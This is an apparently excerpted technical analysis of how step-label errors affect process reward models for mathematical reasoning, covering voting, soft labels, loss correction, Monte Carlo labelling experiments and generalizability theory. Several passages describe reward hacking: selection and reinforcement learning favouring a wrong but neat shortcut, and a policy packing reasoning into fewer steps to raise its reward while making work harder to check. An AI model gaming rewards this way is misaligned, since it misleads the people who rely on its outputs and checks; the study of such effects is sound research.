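A PRM trained under DeepMind's rule will learn the pattern of false alarms, because its input shows how far into the solution each step comes. It will score the last step of a sound ten-step solution at 0.74. That score already includes the risk of a false alarm at every earlier step, so it summarises the solution better than the product of all ten scores, which counts the same risks repeatedly and comes to 0.19.

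The reward model's penalty for late steps is less of a problem when all the candidates are at the same point in a solution. In one of their training methods, Uesato and colleagues had the solver propose 96 versions of the next step and kept the one with the highest score. The penalty applies equally to all 96, so it cannot change their ranking.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

How much extra labels help depends on why labellers make mistakes. Three causes have different effects: random flips, whose probability depends only on whether the step is correct; how strictly a labeller judges; and ambiguity in the rubric that all labellers resolve the same way.

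Voting works well against random flips. If three people label every step and err independently, a majority vote cuts the false alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% and the miss rate from 40% to 35%. The miss rate falls only slightly because voting helps little when error rates are near one half. Even so, the sound 35-step solution now scores 0.91 and the flawed five-step one still scores 0.35, so the ranking is right again.

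Differences in labellers' severity average out if the project assigns steps at random. If a strict labeller with a 10% false alarm rate and a lenient one with a 2% rate each label half the steps, the PRM behaves as if the rate were 6%, and averaging does not remove that remaining error. The PRM can't distinguish strict labellers from lenient ones because the text of a step doesn't show who labelled it.

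Random assignment matters here. If the strict labeller handles all the geometry, the PRM will score sound geometry steps 0.90 and other sound steps 0.98. This does little harm when a user compares several geometric solutions to the same problem, but more if one solution uses coordinates, another uses angles, and different people labelled the two styles.

Labelling errors caused by shared ambiguity do not average out. PRM800K's labellers had instructions to reject steps that took too long to verify. Suppose they reject 60% of true but terse steps. The PRM will score such steps 0.40, the same score it gives a subtle error that labellers miss 40% of the time, and adding labellers will not separate the two. Majority voting makes this worse, because a majority of five labellers would reject 68% of the terse steps.

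If labellers tend to mislabel terse steps, a process reward model (PRM) can learn the same mistake and repeat it on new solutions, because terseness is visible in a step's text. It can also learn to score persuasive errors as correct if all labellers miss them.

Variation in the miss rate can also cause individual steps to be ranked in the wrong order. A step that is certainly wrong but contains a subtle error scores 0.40, while a step with a 30% chance of being correct scores only 0.31 if its possible errors are so obvious that labellers miss just 2% of them. The 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues shows that rankings can survive if labelling is noisiest for items whose true label is most uncertain. Persuasive errors don't meet that condition, because labellers often miss them even though there is no real doubt that the step is wrong.

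### What selection and reinforcement learning do with the errors

Best-of-N selection picks the solution with the highest PRM score, so it favours solutions that the PRM overrates. Suppose a problem has a sound but fussy solution, which labellers accept 90% of the time, and a neat but wrong shortcut, which they accept 98% of the time. The solver writes the sound solution in 20% of its attempts, the shortcut in 1%, and something obviously wrong in the rest. A PRM that learns these acceptance rates scores the shortcut highest, so best-of-N selects it whenever it appears among the attempts.

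A single attempt is right 20% of the time. Choosing the best of 20 raises this to 81%, because the 20 usually include a sound solution and not the shortcut. Choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 37%, because the shortcut has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 attempts. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild decline of this kind in their outcome-trained model on the easiest problems, but not in their PRM.

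Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward model, though it tolerates purely random errors surprisingly well. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the solver writes several solutions to a problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. If a checker accepts correct solutions with probability $1-a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, the average advantage of being correct is $1-a-b$, the same factor as before. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of GRPO, wrong solutions die out if this factor is positive and take over if it is negative. If it is zero, training drifts.

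In that model, noise changes only the speed of learning, but it can change it a lot. Cutting the remaining share of wrong solutions by a factor of 100 eventually takes 10 times as much training with perfect rewards, but 100 times as much if there are any false alarms. This is because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. With perfect rewards, the spread shrinks as wrong solutions become rare, which magnifies the signal from the few that remain. False alarms stop the spread from shrinking.

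El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise lowers the final accuracy too. Their conclusion is more pessimistic because they include a penalty for moving away from the original model, which many developers use. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each solution by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its average reward. If a solver starts out right half the time and $\beta=0.5$, it ends at 88% accuracy with perfect rewards and 76% with $a=0.03$ and $b=0.40$. With a much weaker penalty, such as $\beta=0.01$, it ends near 100% in both cases.

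The neat shortcut is far more dangerous. It gets a reward of 0.98, while the sound solution gets 0.90, so $1-a-b$ is −0.08 for this pair, even if the factor for all steps together is well above zero. With $\beta=0.01$, training multiplies the odds of the shortcut relative to the sound solution by $e^8$, or about 3,000. A solver that preferred the sound solution by 20 to 1 before training prefers the shortcut by about 150 to 1 afterwards.

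The main conclusion of *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, is also that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It describes arithmetic experiments in which the damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the solver produced that trigger at the start. In these experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting.

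Most of those studies concern checkers of final answers or programs. A process reward model (PRM) differs because it gives the same step the same score every time, so labellers' random mistakes don't reach the policy as random rewards. With a large training set, the mistakes instead narrow the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect steps. If the data is thin, or the network memorises individual labels, they become fixed errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

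A policy can also exploit random errors when the reward is summed over steps. With the reward $\log s_t$, each correct step that scores 0.97 lowers the total reward by about 0.03, and the product of ten such scores is 0.74. If the policy puts the same reasoning into two long steps that still score 0.97 each, the product rises to 0.94, even though the mathematics is no better and people will find it harder to check.

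### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, training can undo the distortion. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with a combination of the losses for both labels. Write $\ell_+$ for the loss if the right label is "correct" and $\ell_-$ for the loss if it is "incorrect". The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_+=\frac{(1-b)\,\ell_+-a\,\ell_-}{1-a-b}\qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_-=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell_--b\,\ell_+}{1-a-b}$$

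Labellers mark a correct step as correct with probability $1-a$ and as wrong with probability $a$. When the corrected losses for these two labels are averaged with those probabilities, the $\ell_-$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell_+$. The same happens for wrong steps, so on average the PRM trains as if the labels were perfect.

With $a=0.03$ and $b=0.40$, the corrected loss for a flagged step is 1.70 times the loss for an "incorrect" label minus 0.70 times the loss for a "correct" one. Because of the negative term, a network that memorises its training labels can push the corrected log loss down without limit. The theorem of Natarajan and colleagues covers only bounded losses, which excludes log loss.

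Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this approach backward correction and compare it with a forward version. Here the network produces an estimate $\hat q$ of the true probability, and training passes the estimate through the noise formula before comparing it with the label. The loss for a "correct" label becomes

$$-\log\big(b+(1-a-b)\,\hat q\big)$$

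The forward-corrected loss has no negative terms, and it limits the damage from any single label. In the test-score problem, the PRM gave the wrong step 0.30. If a labeller passes that step by mistake, the ordinary loss pulls the estimate upwards with a slope of 3.3. The forward-corrected loss pulls with a slope of only 1.0, because it accounts for labellers missing 40% of such errors.

Forward correction usually did better in tests by Patrini and colleagues on images and film reviews. In a test on handwritten digits, 60% of the labels for certain digits were switched to a similar digit. Accuracy was 53% without correction and 97% with forward correction using the true error rates, but only 65% when the rates were estimated from the noisy data.

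Both corrections need separate values for $a$ and $b$, not just an overall error rate. Gupta and Joshi repeat the figure of about 20% wrong labels in PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues report that 73% of its steps count as correct. If the 20% is a share of steps, the two figures are compatible with a 43% miss rate and no false alarms or a 21% false alarm rate and no misses. Correcting for these two cases would shift the PRM's scores in opposite directions.

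The error rates used in the correction must also match the type of step. Suppose labellers miss 40% of subtle errors but 10% of errors overall, and the developer corrects every score with $b=0.10$. A subtle error's score falls from 0.40 to 0.34, which is still far from 0. For the neat shortcut that labellers accept 98% of the time, the correction raises the score from 0.98 to the maximum of 1, which doesn't help. Correction works for random flips and for known differences between types of step, but it can't fix a shared error that nobody has identified.

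El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a reward model's error rates and used them to correct the rewards in reinforcement learning, which improved accuracy on mathematics by up to 6.7 percentage points. Their theory allows error rates to vary between problems but assumes they are the same for all solutions to a given problem. However, a policy exploits differences between those solutions.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

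Developers who don't know the error rates may still have several labels per step. They can take a majority vote, or they can keep the disagreement as a soft label. If three of five labellers accept a step, its soft label is 0.6. The log loss used by Xie and colleagues accepts any label $y$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\sum_t\big[y_t\log s_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-s_t)\big]$$

The best score for a group of similar steps is the average of their soft labels. This average is $b+(1-a-b)q$, the same value the PRM would reach if it trained on each label separately. Soft labels therefore reduce the random variation in the training data but do not change the distortion.

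Whether a vote is better depends on how many labellers make the mistake. These are the average labels that five independent labellers would produce:

| Kind of step | Soft label | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted by 97% of labellers | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| Wrong, accepted by 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, accepted by 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Wrong, accepted by 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Voting makes labels more accurate for errors that most labellers catch, but less accurate for errors that most miss. For the most persuasive errors, it leaves a gap of less than 0.01 between right and wrong steps, which a trained network is unlikely to reproduce. The soft labels keep a gap of 0.07 because one labeller in ten noticed the error.

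Soft labels suit ambiguous instructions best. If the rubric allows two labels for a step, a soft label of 0.6 accurately describes how labellers apply it, whereas a vote would wrongly imply that only one label is right. But the 0.6 alone doesn't show whether the other 40% of labellers disliked a terse step or found a real error. If some labellers are known to be more accurate, a Dawid–Skene model can give their labels more weight. In the earlier example, where Ann flagged a step and two weaker labellers passed it, the soft label would be 0.67 by simple counting and 0.21 with the weights.

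Most step labels come from one person, so there is often no disagreement between annotators to preserve. A substitute is to mix each label with the model's prediction, which the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label refurbishment. Xie and colleagues use a selective version for Monte Carlo labels. They replace a label with the PRM's score when the two differ by more than a threshold, then start training again. They argue that once other filters have removed most of the noise, a large difference is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction.

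That reasoning is sound for random flips but risky for errors that labellers share. With a threshold of 0.5, the average label for a subtle error that 40% of labellers accept improves from 0.40 to 0.16 after one round. For a persuasive error that 90% accept, the average worsens from 0.90 to 0.99, because the PRM has learned to score the error as correct and its scores now override the labels of the few labellers who were right.

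## Experiments on training with noisy step labels

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of labelling errors by training the same PRM twice on the same solutions, once with accurate human labels and once with less accurate ones. Human labels are expensive, so most experiments on noisy step labels use machine-made labels instead. These experiments show how PRMs respond to label errors, but machines and people make different errors, so the results may not hold for human labels.

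### Neutral labels

One small experiment does concern human labels. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K to predict the probability that each step is positive, neutral or negative. They then scored steps in two ways, using either the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities or the positive probability alone. A step with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% scores 0.9 the first way and 0.5 the second. They combined the step scores by taking either their product or their minimum, which gave the four best-of-1860 results reported earlier. These all lie between 77.4% and 78.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

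All four results come from PRMs trained on the same three labels. Only the interpretation of the scores changed, so the experiment can't show what a PRM would have learned if labellers had used neutral differently, or if the developer had merged two of the labels before training. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral as positive when they trained their own PRM on PRM800K, but they don't report a version that counted it as negative.

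The comparison still gives weak evidence that if labellers often confuse neutral with positive, this probably does little harm to best-of-N selection. Adding the two probabilities removes the effect of this confusion and using the positive probability alone does not, yet both methods selected solutions about equally well. The experiment provides no evidence about confusion between neutral and negative, which affects both methods.

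Lightman and colleagues also tested label quality more directly, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small outcome reward models on identical solutions with two sets of labels. One set marked a solution correct if its final answer was correct, and the other only if the large PRM classified every step as acceptable. The models trained on the second set were noticeably better at best-of-N selection, probably because checking only the final answer marks solutions correct even when they reach it through bad reasoning. Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that systematic label errors harm training.

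### Labels made by sampling

To produce a Monte Carlo label for a step, a language model, here called the sampling model, continues the solution from that step several times, and a script checks the final answers. The usual "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

These labels go wrong in two typical ways. In the first, the sampling model corrects a wrong step later in the solution. Xie and colleagues give an example where the problem is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A continuation that corrects this mistake can still reach the right answer, 40, and the wrong step is then labeled "correct". A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored this step 0.89.

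In the second, the step is correct, but the sampling model makes mistakes after it. This happens mostly on hard problems, where every continuation may fail no matter how good the step is.

More sampling reduces one error and increases the other. If each continuation succeeds with probability $r$ and there are $K$ of them, the hard rule labels the step correct with probability

$$1-(1-r)^K$$

Suppose the success rate $r$ is 0.1 for both a wrong step on an easy problem and a right step on a hard one. With eight continuations, each step has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct". With 16, the chance rises to 81%, so the right step is mislabeled less often and the wrong step more often. No number of continuations can separate the two steps, because they have the same success rate.

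### Correcting Monte Carlo labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise on ProcessBench with eight continuations per step. The labels derived from these continuations differed from the experts' on where the first error was, or whether there was one, in 51.8% of solutions when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations and 56.2% when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Xie and colleagues found a lower rate in PRM800K, with mismatches on 33% to 39% of steps, but they counted individual steps, whereas in *SCAN* one misplaced error makes a whole solution count as noisy.

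The labeling errors varied with the sampling model's ability. Labels that placed the first mistake too early came mainly from problems the model seldom solved, which fits the idea that it continued wrongly from correct steps. For the Qwen model, labels that placed the mistake too late came mainly from problems the model nearly always solved, where it could repair a mistake in someone else's solution.

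Ding and colleagues used the model's success rate on each problem to correct the labels. They took sound examples only from problems that the model usually solved, and labelled the steps of wrong-answer solutions only if the success rate was high enough. For the two steps just before the first one labelled wrong, they also replaced the hard label with

$$\min\left(\frac{c}{S},\,1\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of continuations from that step that succeed and $S$ is the model's success rate on the whole problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time, but only three of eight continuations from a certain step succeed. The hard label is 1 and the corrected label is 0.375/0.8, or 0.47. The drop in the success rate suggests that the solution may already have gone wrong.

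The correction reduced the share of noisy solutions to 29.4% for the Qwen model and 19.1% for the Llama model. Part of that reduction presumably came from leaving out hard problems, so the cleaner labels also cover easier ones.

The abstract of *SCAN* reports that the ProcessBench score rose from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the base model prompted to find errors, before any PRM training. A fairer comparison used about 100,000 solutions and combined the Monte Carlo labels with judgements from a stronger language model, QwQ-32B. The PRM scored 52.5 when trained on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 when trained on corrected ones. Accuracy in best-of-8 selection rose from 69.0% to 70.3%.

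Ding and colleagues also found that adding certain sets of synthetic problems made their PRM considerably worse. They suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. A wrong reference answer is especially harmful to this method because it can corrupt every label on the problem.

Xie and colleagues corrected the two kinds of error separately. For rescued steps, they had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step. If it did, the success no longer counted in the step's favour. This raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%, depending on the models used (chance agreement would be 50%). For the remaining errors, they used the label replacement described in the previous section, in three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

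All three of their 7-billion-parameter PRMs used the same 128,000 solutions, so the comparison isolates the labels better than most:

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Rescued steps corrected | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Three rounds of label replacement added | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The first correction may have helped slightly more than the table shows, because the accuracies printed beside the 44.3 imply an F1 of about 47. The gain from label replacement is harder to interpret because the third PRM had more rounds of training than the second, and no PRM in the comparison spent those extra rounds on unchanged labels. About 30% of the labels also still differed from the human ones after the first correction, although Xie and colleagues assume that little noise remains by then. The method may have worked anyway because a PRM's score for a step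 reflects many labels on similar steps, so it can be more accurate than any single label.

### Fewer solutions with better labels

Li and colleagues left the labels alone and changed which solutions the PRM trained on. Their data consisted of 565,096 solutions to problems with images, with 3.17 million Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations each. They ranked the solutions by

$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,R$$

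where $p$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate from those steps. A solution with six of ten steps labelled correct and an $R$ of 0.6 scores 0.17. If $R$ is only 0.1, the score drops to 0.03, because many of the "correct" labels probably rest on a lucky continuation. A solution with every step labelled correct and an $R$ of 0.95 scores 0.05. The ranking therefore favours solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose "correct" labels look trustworthy.

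Training on the best-ranked 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5 on VisualProcessBench, compared with 65.1 for all the data and 62.9 for a random 10%. With a second base model, the figures were 64.6, 65.6 and 62.0, in the same order. The advantage over random selection seems real, but the differences from the full data are too small to interpret. With the first model, a random 5% scored higher than a random 10%, so results vary by at least half a point by chance.

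The study did not compare its training labels with human ones. Its theory assumes that labels are flipped at random, which describes Monte Carlo errors poorly because those errors depend on the problem and the sampling model.

Its most useful result for label quality comes from a side experiment on the hard rule. Li and colleagues kept the solutions and continuations the same and changed only how many of the 16 continuations had to succeed. F1 was 65.1 when the rule required one success, 64.3 for two, and 63.0 for three. Soft labels gave the lowest F1, 61.5. The order was the same for the second base model.

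A stricter rule removes some rescued wrong steps, but it also rejects more right ones. If 10% of continuations from a right step succeed, the chance that the step is labeled wrong is 19% when one success is enough and 79% when the rule requires three. The stricter labels made the PRM worse, so the extra false alarms apparently hurt more than the reduction in misses helped. This fits the derivation in the previous section, where a small false alarm rate could do more harm than a much larger miss rate.

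### Human, Monte Carlo and model-judged labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of label sources. Alibaba's Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same base model on labels from people, from sampled continuations (Monte Carlo labels) and from a language model that judged each step. One of the two Monte Carlo sets was Math-Shepherd, a widely used public dataset. The last row of the table shows the PRM that the team released.

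| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 67.6% |

The PRM trained on human labels scored much higher on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on labels from either the judge or the sampled continuations alone, and it used fewer training samples. It also did well on Olympiad problems, even though PRM800K covers only the easier MATH problems. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported the same score of 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K, and scores between 26.6 and 42.1 for the other open PRMs in their comparison.

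Only the second and third rows isolate the effect of the labels, because they share the same solutions. Training on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher than training on the Monte Carlo labels. The human labels are for different solutions, most of them wrong solutions that OpenAI's PRM had rated highly, and these may be better training material whoever labels them. The two Monte Carlo rows are 11 points apart, which shows how much the choice of solutions and sampling model can matter. Some of the human labels' lead over Math-Shepherd could therefore have causes other than the labels themselves.

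The errors of these PRMs differ as much as their scores. The next table covers ProcessBench's solutions to OlympiadBench problems and includes the best corrected PRMs from Ding and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues.

| Source of labels | Finds the first error in flawed solutions | Accepts sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 12.7% | 41.3% |
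| Monte Carlo, corrected (Xie and colleagues) | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Monte Carlo, corrected (Ding and colleagues) | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Language-model judge | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 55.7% | 85.5% |

The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the error-free solutions. These average 8.7 steps, so that rate corresponds to flagging about 10% of correct steps, compared with 1.5% for the PRM trained on human labels. Training on correct steps mislabelled as wrong would be expected to cause many false alarms on hard problems, and both corrected PRMs still have this weakness. The PRM from Ding and colleagues beats the one trained on human labels on average, 59.1 to 56.5, but its lead comes mostly from grade-school problems. On OlympiadBench it scores 45.9, against 50.7 for the PRM trained on human labels.

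The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels has a low false alarm rate. This is encouraging, because the dataset's instructions told labellers to reject correct steps that took too long to verify. If many negative labels had been given for that reason, the PRM would probably reject many sound but terse solutions. It misses errors far more often than it raises false alarms. This may be because the labellers missed errors, but subtle mistakes are also hard for a model of this size to detect.

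### Keeping only labels that agree

The last row of each table comes from consensus filtering. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of their 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on that 40% did clearly better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

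The released PRM scored 73.5, while the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors, using eight votes. A PRM can therefore become more accurate than one of the labellers it learned from. But filtering can't explain the whole rise from 46.5 to 73.5, because training on the filtered 40% of the earlier data only did as well as training on the judge's labels. The released model also used a larger collection of solutions, with 3 million before filtering and 1.5 million after.

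Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were substantially better afterward. Zhang and colleagues argue that label noise had hidden the difference.

The filter can't remove errors that both methods make, as the audit of labels for bug-exposing tests suggested. It may also remove hard cases that only one method labeled correctly.

### Newer comparisons

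Later work has not settled how human labels compare with the best machine-made ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026), a survey, notes that automatic step labels can still lag behind human labels or a language model's judgements, and that consensus filtering helps. These claims appear to rest on the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so they add little independent evidence.

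In September 2026, Gan and colleagues combined a random fifth of PRM800K with solutions labelled only by outcome, in a ratio of one to three. For each step, their PRM estimates the probability that it breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a flawed one. Suppose a solution is sound with probability 0.9 before a step, and the step would break a sound solution with probability 0.05 and repair a flawed one with probability 0.3. The probability that the solution is sound afterwards is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 0.885. The final probability depends on every earlier step, so an outcome label can influence the estimates for all of them.

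This PRM outperformed the Qwen team's consensus-filtered one by an average of 5.6% in beam search, where the PRM discards weak partial solutions as the solver writes them, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. A small set of human labels can still be useful when combined with cheap outcome labels. The comparison does not show that human labels are better than filtered ones, because the two PRMs also differ in base model and design.

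### What best-of-N accuracy hides

In the Qwen team's comparison, the first four PRMs ranged from 28.9 to 56.5 on ProcessBench but only from 64.3% to 65.9% in best-of-8 selection. The PRM trained on human labels ranked first of the four on ProcessBench and third in selection. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%, which was better than selecting with any of the four PRMs.

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a false step counts as a success. A PRM that correctly rejects this solution because of the false step may select one with a wrong answer instead, which lowers its Best-of-N accuracy.

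ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report results for each of its four problem sets. Across all four, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the first error in about 4% of these solutions, the one trained on human labels in 33%, and the one trained on consensus-filtered data in 56%. The first two PRMs differed by only 0.6 points in best-of-8 selection.

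Some PRMs seem to score little besides the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four public PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. The best way to combine step scores depended on the training labels. Using only the last score selected better solutions than using the product or the minimum when PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse ones when they were trained on labels from humans or an LLM judge. This makes sense because a Monte Carlo label estimates whether the solution will eventually succeed, and by the last step that estimate covers the whole solution.

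Lightman and colleagues compared the two readings of neutral labels only by best-of-N accuracy, so the 0.8-point range is weak evidence about how well the model would locate errors under either reading.

### From Monte Carlo noise to human noise

None of these experiments deliberately flips human step labels, compares one human label per step with several, or trains on the share of people who accept a step. How far their results apply to human labelling errors depends on how similar those errors are to the noise in the experiments.

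Noise in Monte Carlo labels depends on the model that samples the completions. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes after a correct step and recovers more often from a wrong one, so the same step can get a different label when the model changes. Noise in human labels depends on the labellers and their instructions, and a stronger solver affects it only by writing solutions that are harder to check. The correction in *SCAN* has no obvious equivalent for human labels because it requires knowing how often the labeller could solve each problem alone, and projects rarely have that information.

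The poor results for soft Monte Carlo labels are not a reason to avoid keeping human disagreement in the labels, because the two kinds of soft label measure different things. If 60% of continuations from a step succeed, its Monte Carlo label is 0.6 even when the step is certainly right and everyone would accept it, whereas a human soft label of 0.6 means that 40% of annotators objected to the step.

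The gains from correction would probably be smaller with human labels, at least on easier problems. Ding and colleagues started with errors in more than half of their solutions, and Xie and colleagues' PRM trained on uncorrected labels scored 30.4, far below the 56.5 for PRM800K. Correction may help more on Olympiad problems, since even doctoral-level experts often disagreed about the first error.

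The harm from false alarms is more likely to carry over to human labels, because it depends on how users apply step scores and very little on who made the labels. A project that makes its labellers stricter to catch more errors could therefore end up with a worse PRM, as happened when Li and colleagues required more continuations to succeed before counting a step as correct.

Consensus filtering may work even better with people, because human and Monte Carlo labels tend to be wrong on different steps. In the problem about Alice's and Bob's bags, a labeller could easily accept the claim that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour. Nearly all continuations from that step will reach the wrong answer, 1/6, so the Monte Carlo label will probably be right. The labeller is more reliable on the correct step just before it. The solver gets this problem right in 18.5% of attempts.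 If that rate also holds from the correct step, there is a 19% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will be labelled incorrect. Keeping only the steps on which the person and the Monte Carlo label agree would remove both errors, though it would also discard many correct steps on hard problems.

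## Study designs that would measure the noise

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, according to *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003). A generalizability study estimates the variance components, which are the parts of the variation due to steps, labellers, instructions and so on. A decision study then uses those components to predict how reliable the labels would be under a different design, such as three labellers per step instead of one.

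### From variance components to reliability

Suppose a group of labellers all judge the same steps, and a label is 1 if the labeller flags the step and 0 if not. The label from labeller $l$ on step $s$ is

$$X_{sl} = \mu + \nu_s + \nu_l + \nu_{sl}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall share of flags, $\nu_s$ is the step's effect, and $\nu_l$ is the labeller's severity. The remainder, $\nu_{sl}$, includes both disagreements about particular steps and accidental mistakes.

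The usual estimates of the components come from analysis of variance, as Brennan (1992) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*. With $n_s$ steps and $n_l$ labellers,

$$\hat\sigma^2_s = \frac{MS_s - MS_{sl}}{n_l} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_l = \frac{MS_l - MS_{sl}}{n_s} \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{sl} = MS_{sl}$$

$MS_s$ is $n_l$ times the variance of the steps' average labels, $MS_l$ is $n_s$ times the variance of the labellers' averages, and $MS_{sl}$ is the mean square of what remains.

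Suppose the variances are 0.12 for steps, 0.01 for labellers and 0.07 for the remainder. These numbers are invented, because no project appears to have published real ones for step labels. They add up to 0.20, the variance of yes-or-no labels when 28% of them are flags. That share is close to the 27% of steps that PRM800K's labellers rejected. A labeller variance of 0.01 means that labellers' flag rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so on the same steps a fairly lenient labeller might flag 18% and a fairly strict one 38%.

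The index of dependability, $\Phi$, is the share of the variance in the average of $n$ labels that comes from the steps:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + (\sigma^2_l + \sigma^2_{sl})/n}$$

It is 0.60 with one labeller and 0.82 with three. Reaching 0.90 would take six labellers, and 0.95 would take 13.

This index measures absolute reliability, because it counts differences in labellers' severity as error. A related coefficient ignores those differences and gives 0.63 for one labeller. It suits a contest in which the same judges score everyone, because a strict judge then lowers every score equally. The absolute index is better for step labels, because different people label different solutions and a PRM trains on the labels without correcting for severity.

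For yes-or-no labels, $\Phi$ for one labeller is nearly the same number as kappa or alpha. The advantage of the method is the breakdown behind it. When Ann and Ben each flag 50 of 1,000 steps and overlap on 20, the components are 0.018 for steps, zero for labellers and 0.030 for the remainder. When Ann flags 80 and Ben flags 20 of the same 80, the labeller component rises to 0.002. $\Phi$ hardly moves, from 0.37 to 0.38. (Two labellers are far too few to estimate how much labellers in general differ, so the 0.002 describes only Ann and Ben.)

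### Limits of treating labels as numbers

Scoring negative, neutral and positive as 0, 1 and 2 assumes equal spacing, which PRM800K's definitions give little reason to believe. High agreement would not show that the scale is sound, since Sachdeva and Boudol found high alphas on questions whose categories were out of order. It is safer to run the analysis twice with yes-or-no labels, once for negative against the rest and once for positive against the rest.

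Even then, a variance component is an average, and very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same value. The error variance of 0.08 in the example could come from labellers splitting evenly on 32% of steps and agreeing completely on the rest. It could also come from labellers who each depart from the common view on about 9% of steps, with no step especially contentious. $\Phi$ is 0.60 in both cases. Voting would fix nearly all of the errors in the second case, but in the first its result would be random on the contested steps, and the project should rewrite its instructions instead. A histogram of how many labellers flagged each step would show which case applies. Rasch and Dawid–Skene models also help, because they don't treat the labels as quantities.

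### More sources of variation

Real step labels vary for more than three reasons. Steps belong to solutions, labellers have good and bad days, and projects revise their instructions.

| Component | Example | Data that separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | One solution has many wrong steps | Two or more labellers per solution |
| Step within a solution | Step 3 is wrong and the others are right | Two or more labellers per step |
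| Labeller | Ann flags more steps than Ben | Shared steps, or random assignment |
| Labeller and solution | Ben misreads a problem and misjudges five steps in a row | Several labellers on solutions with several steps |
| Labeller and step | Ann always rejects the factorisation of 20! without working | The same labellers on the same steps twice |
| Instruction version | One version produces more flags everywhere | Random assignment of versions |
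| Version and step | One version makes labellers reject terse steps only | Both versions on the same steps |
| Occasion | Ben overlooks a minus sign late in the day | The same labellers on the same steps twice |

When each step has only one label, that label combines the step's quality, the labeller's opinion of it and any slip, and no calculation can separate the three. If the project assigned solutions at random, labellers' flag rates would still reveal differences in severity. But step quality would remain mixed with slips and labellers' opinions of particular steps, so even 800,000 single labels give no estimate of reliability.

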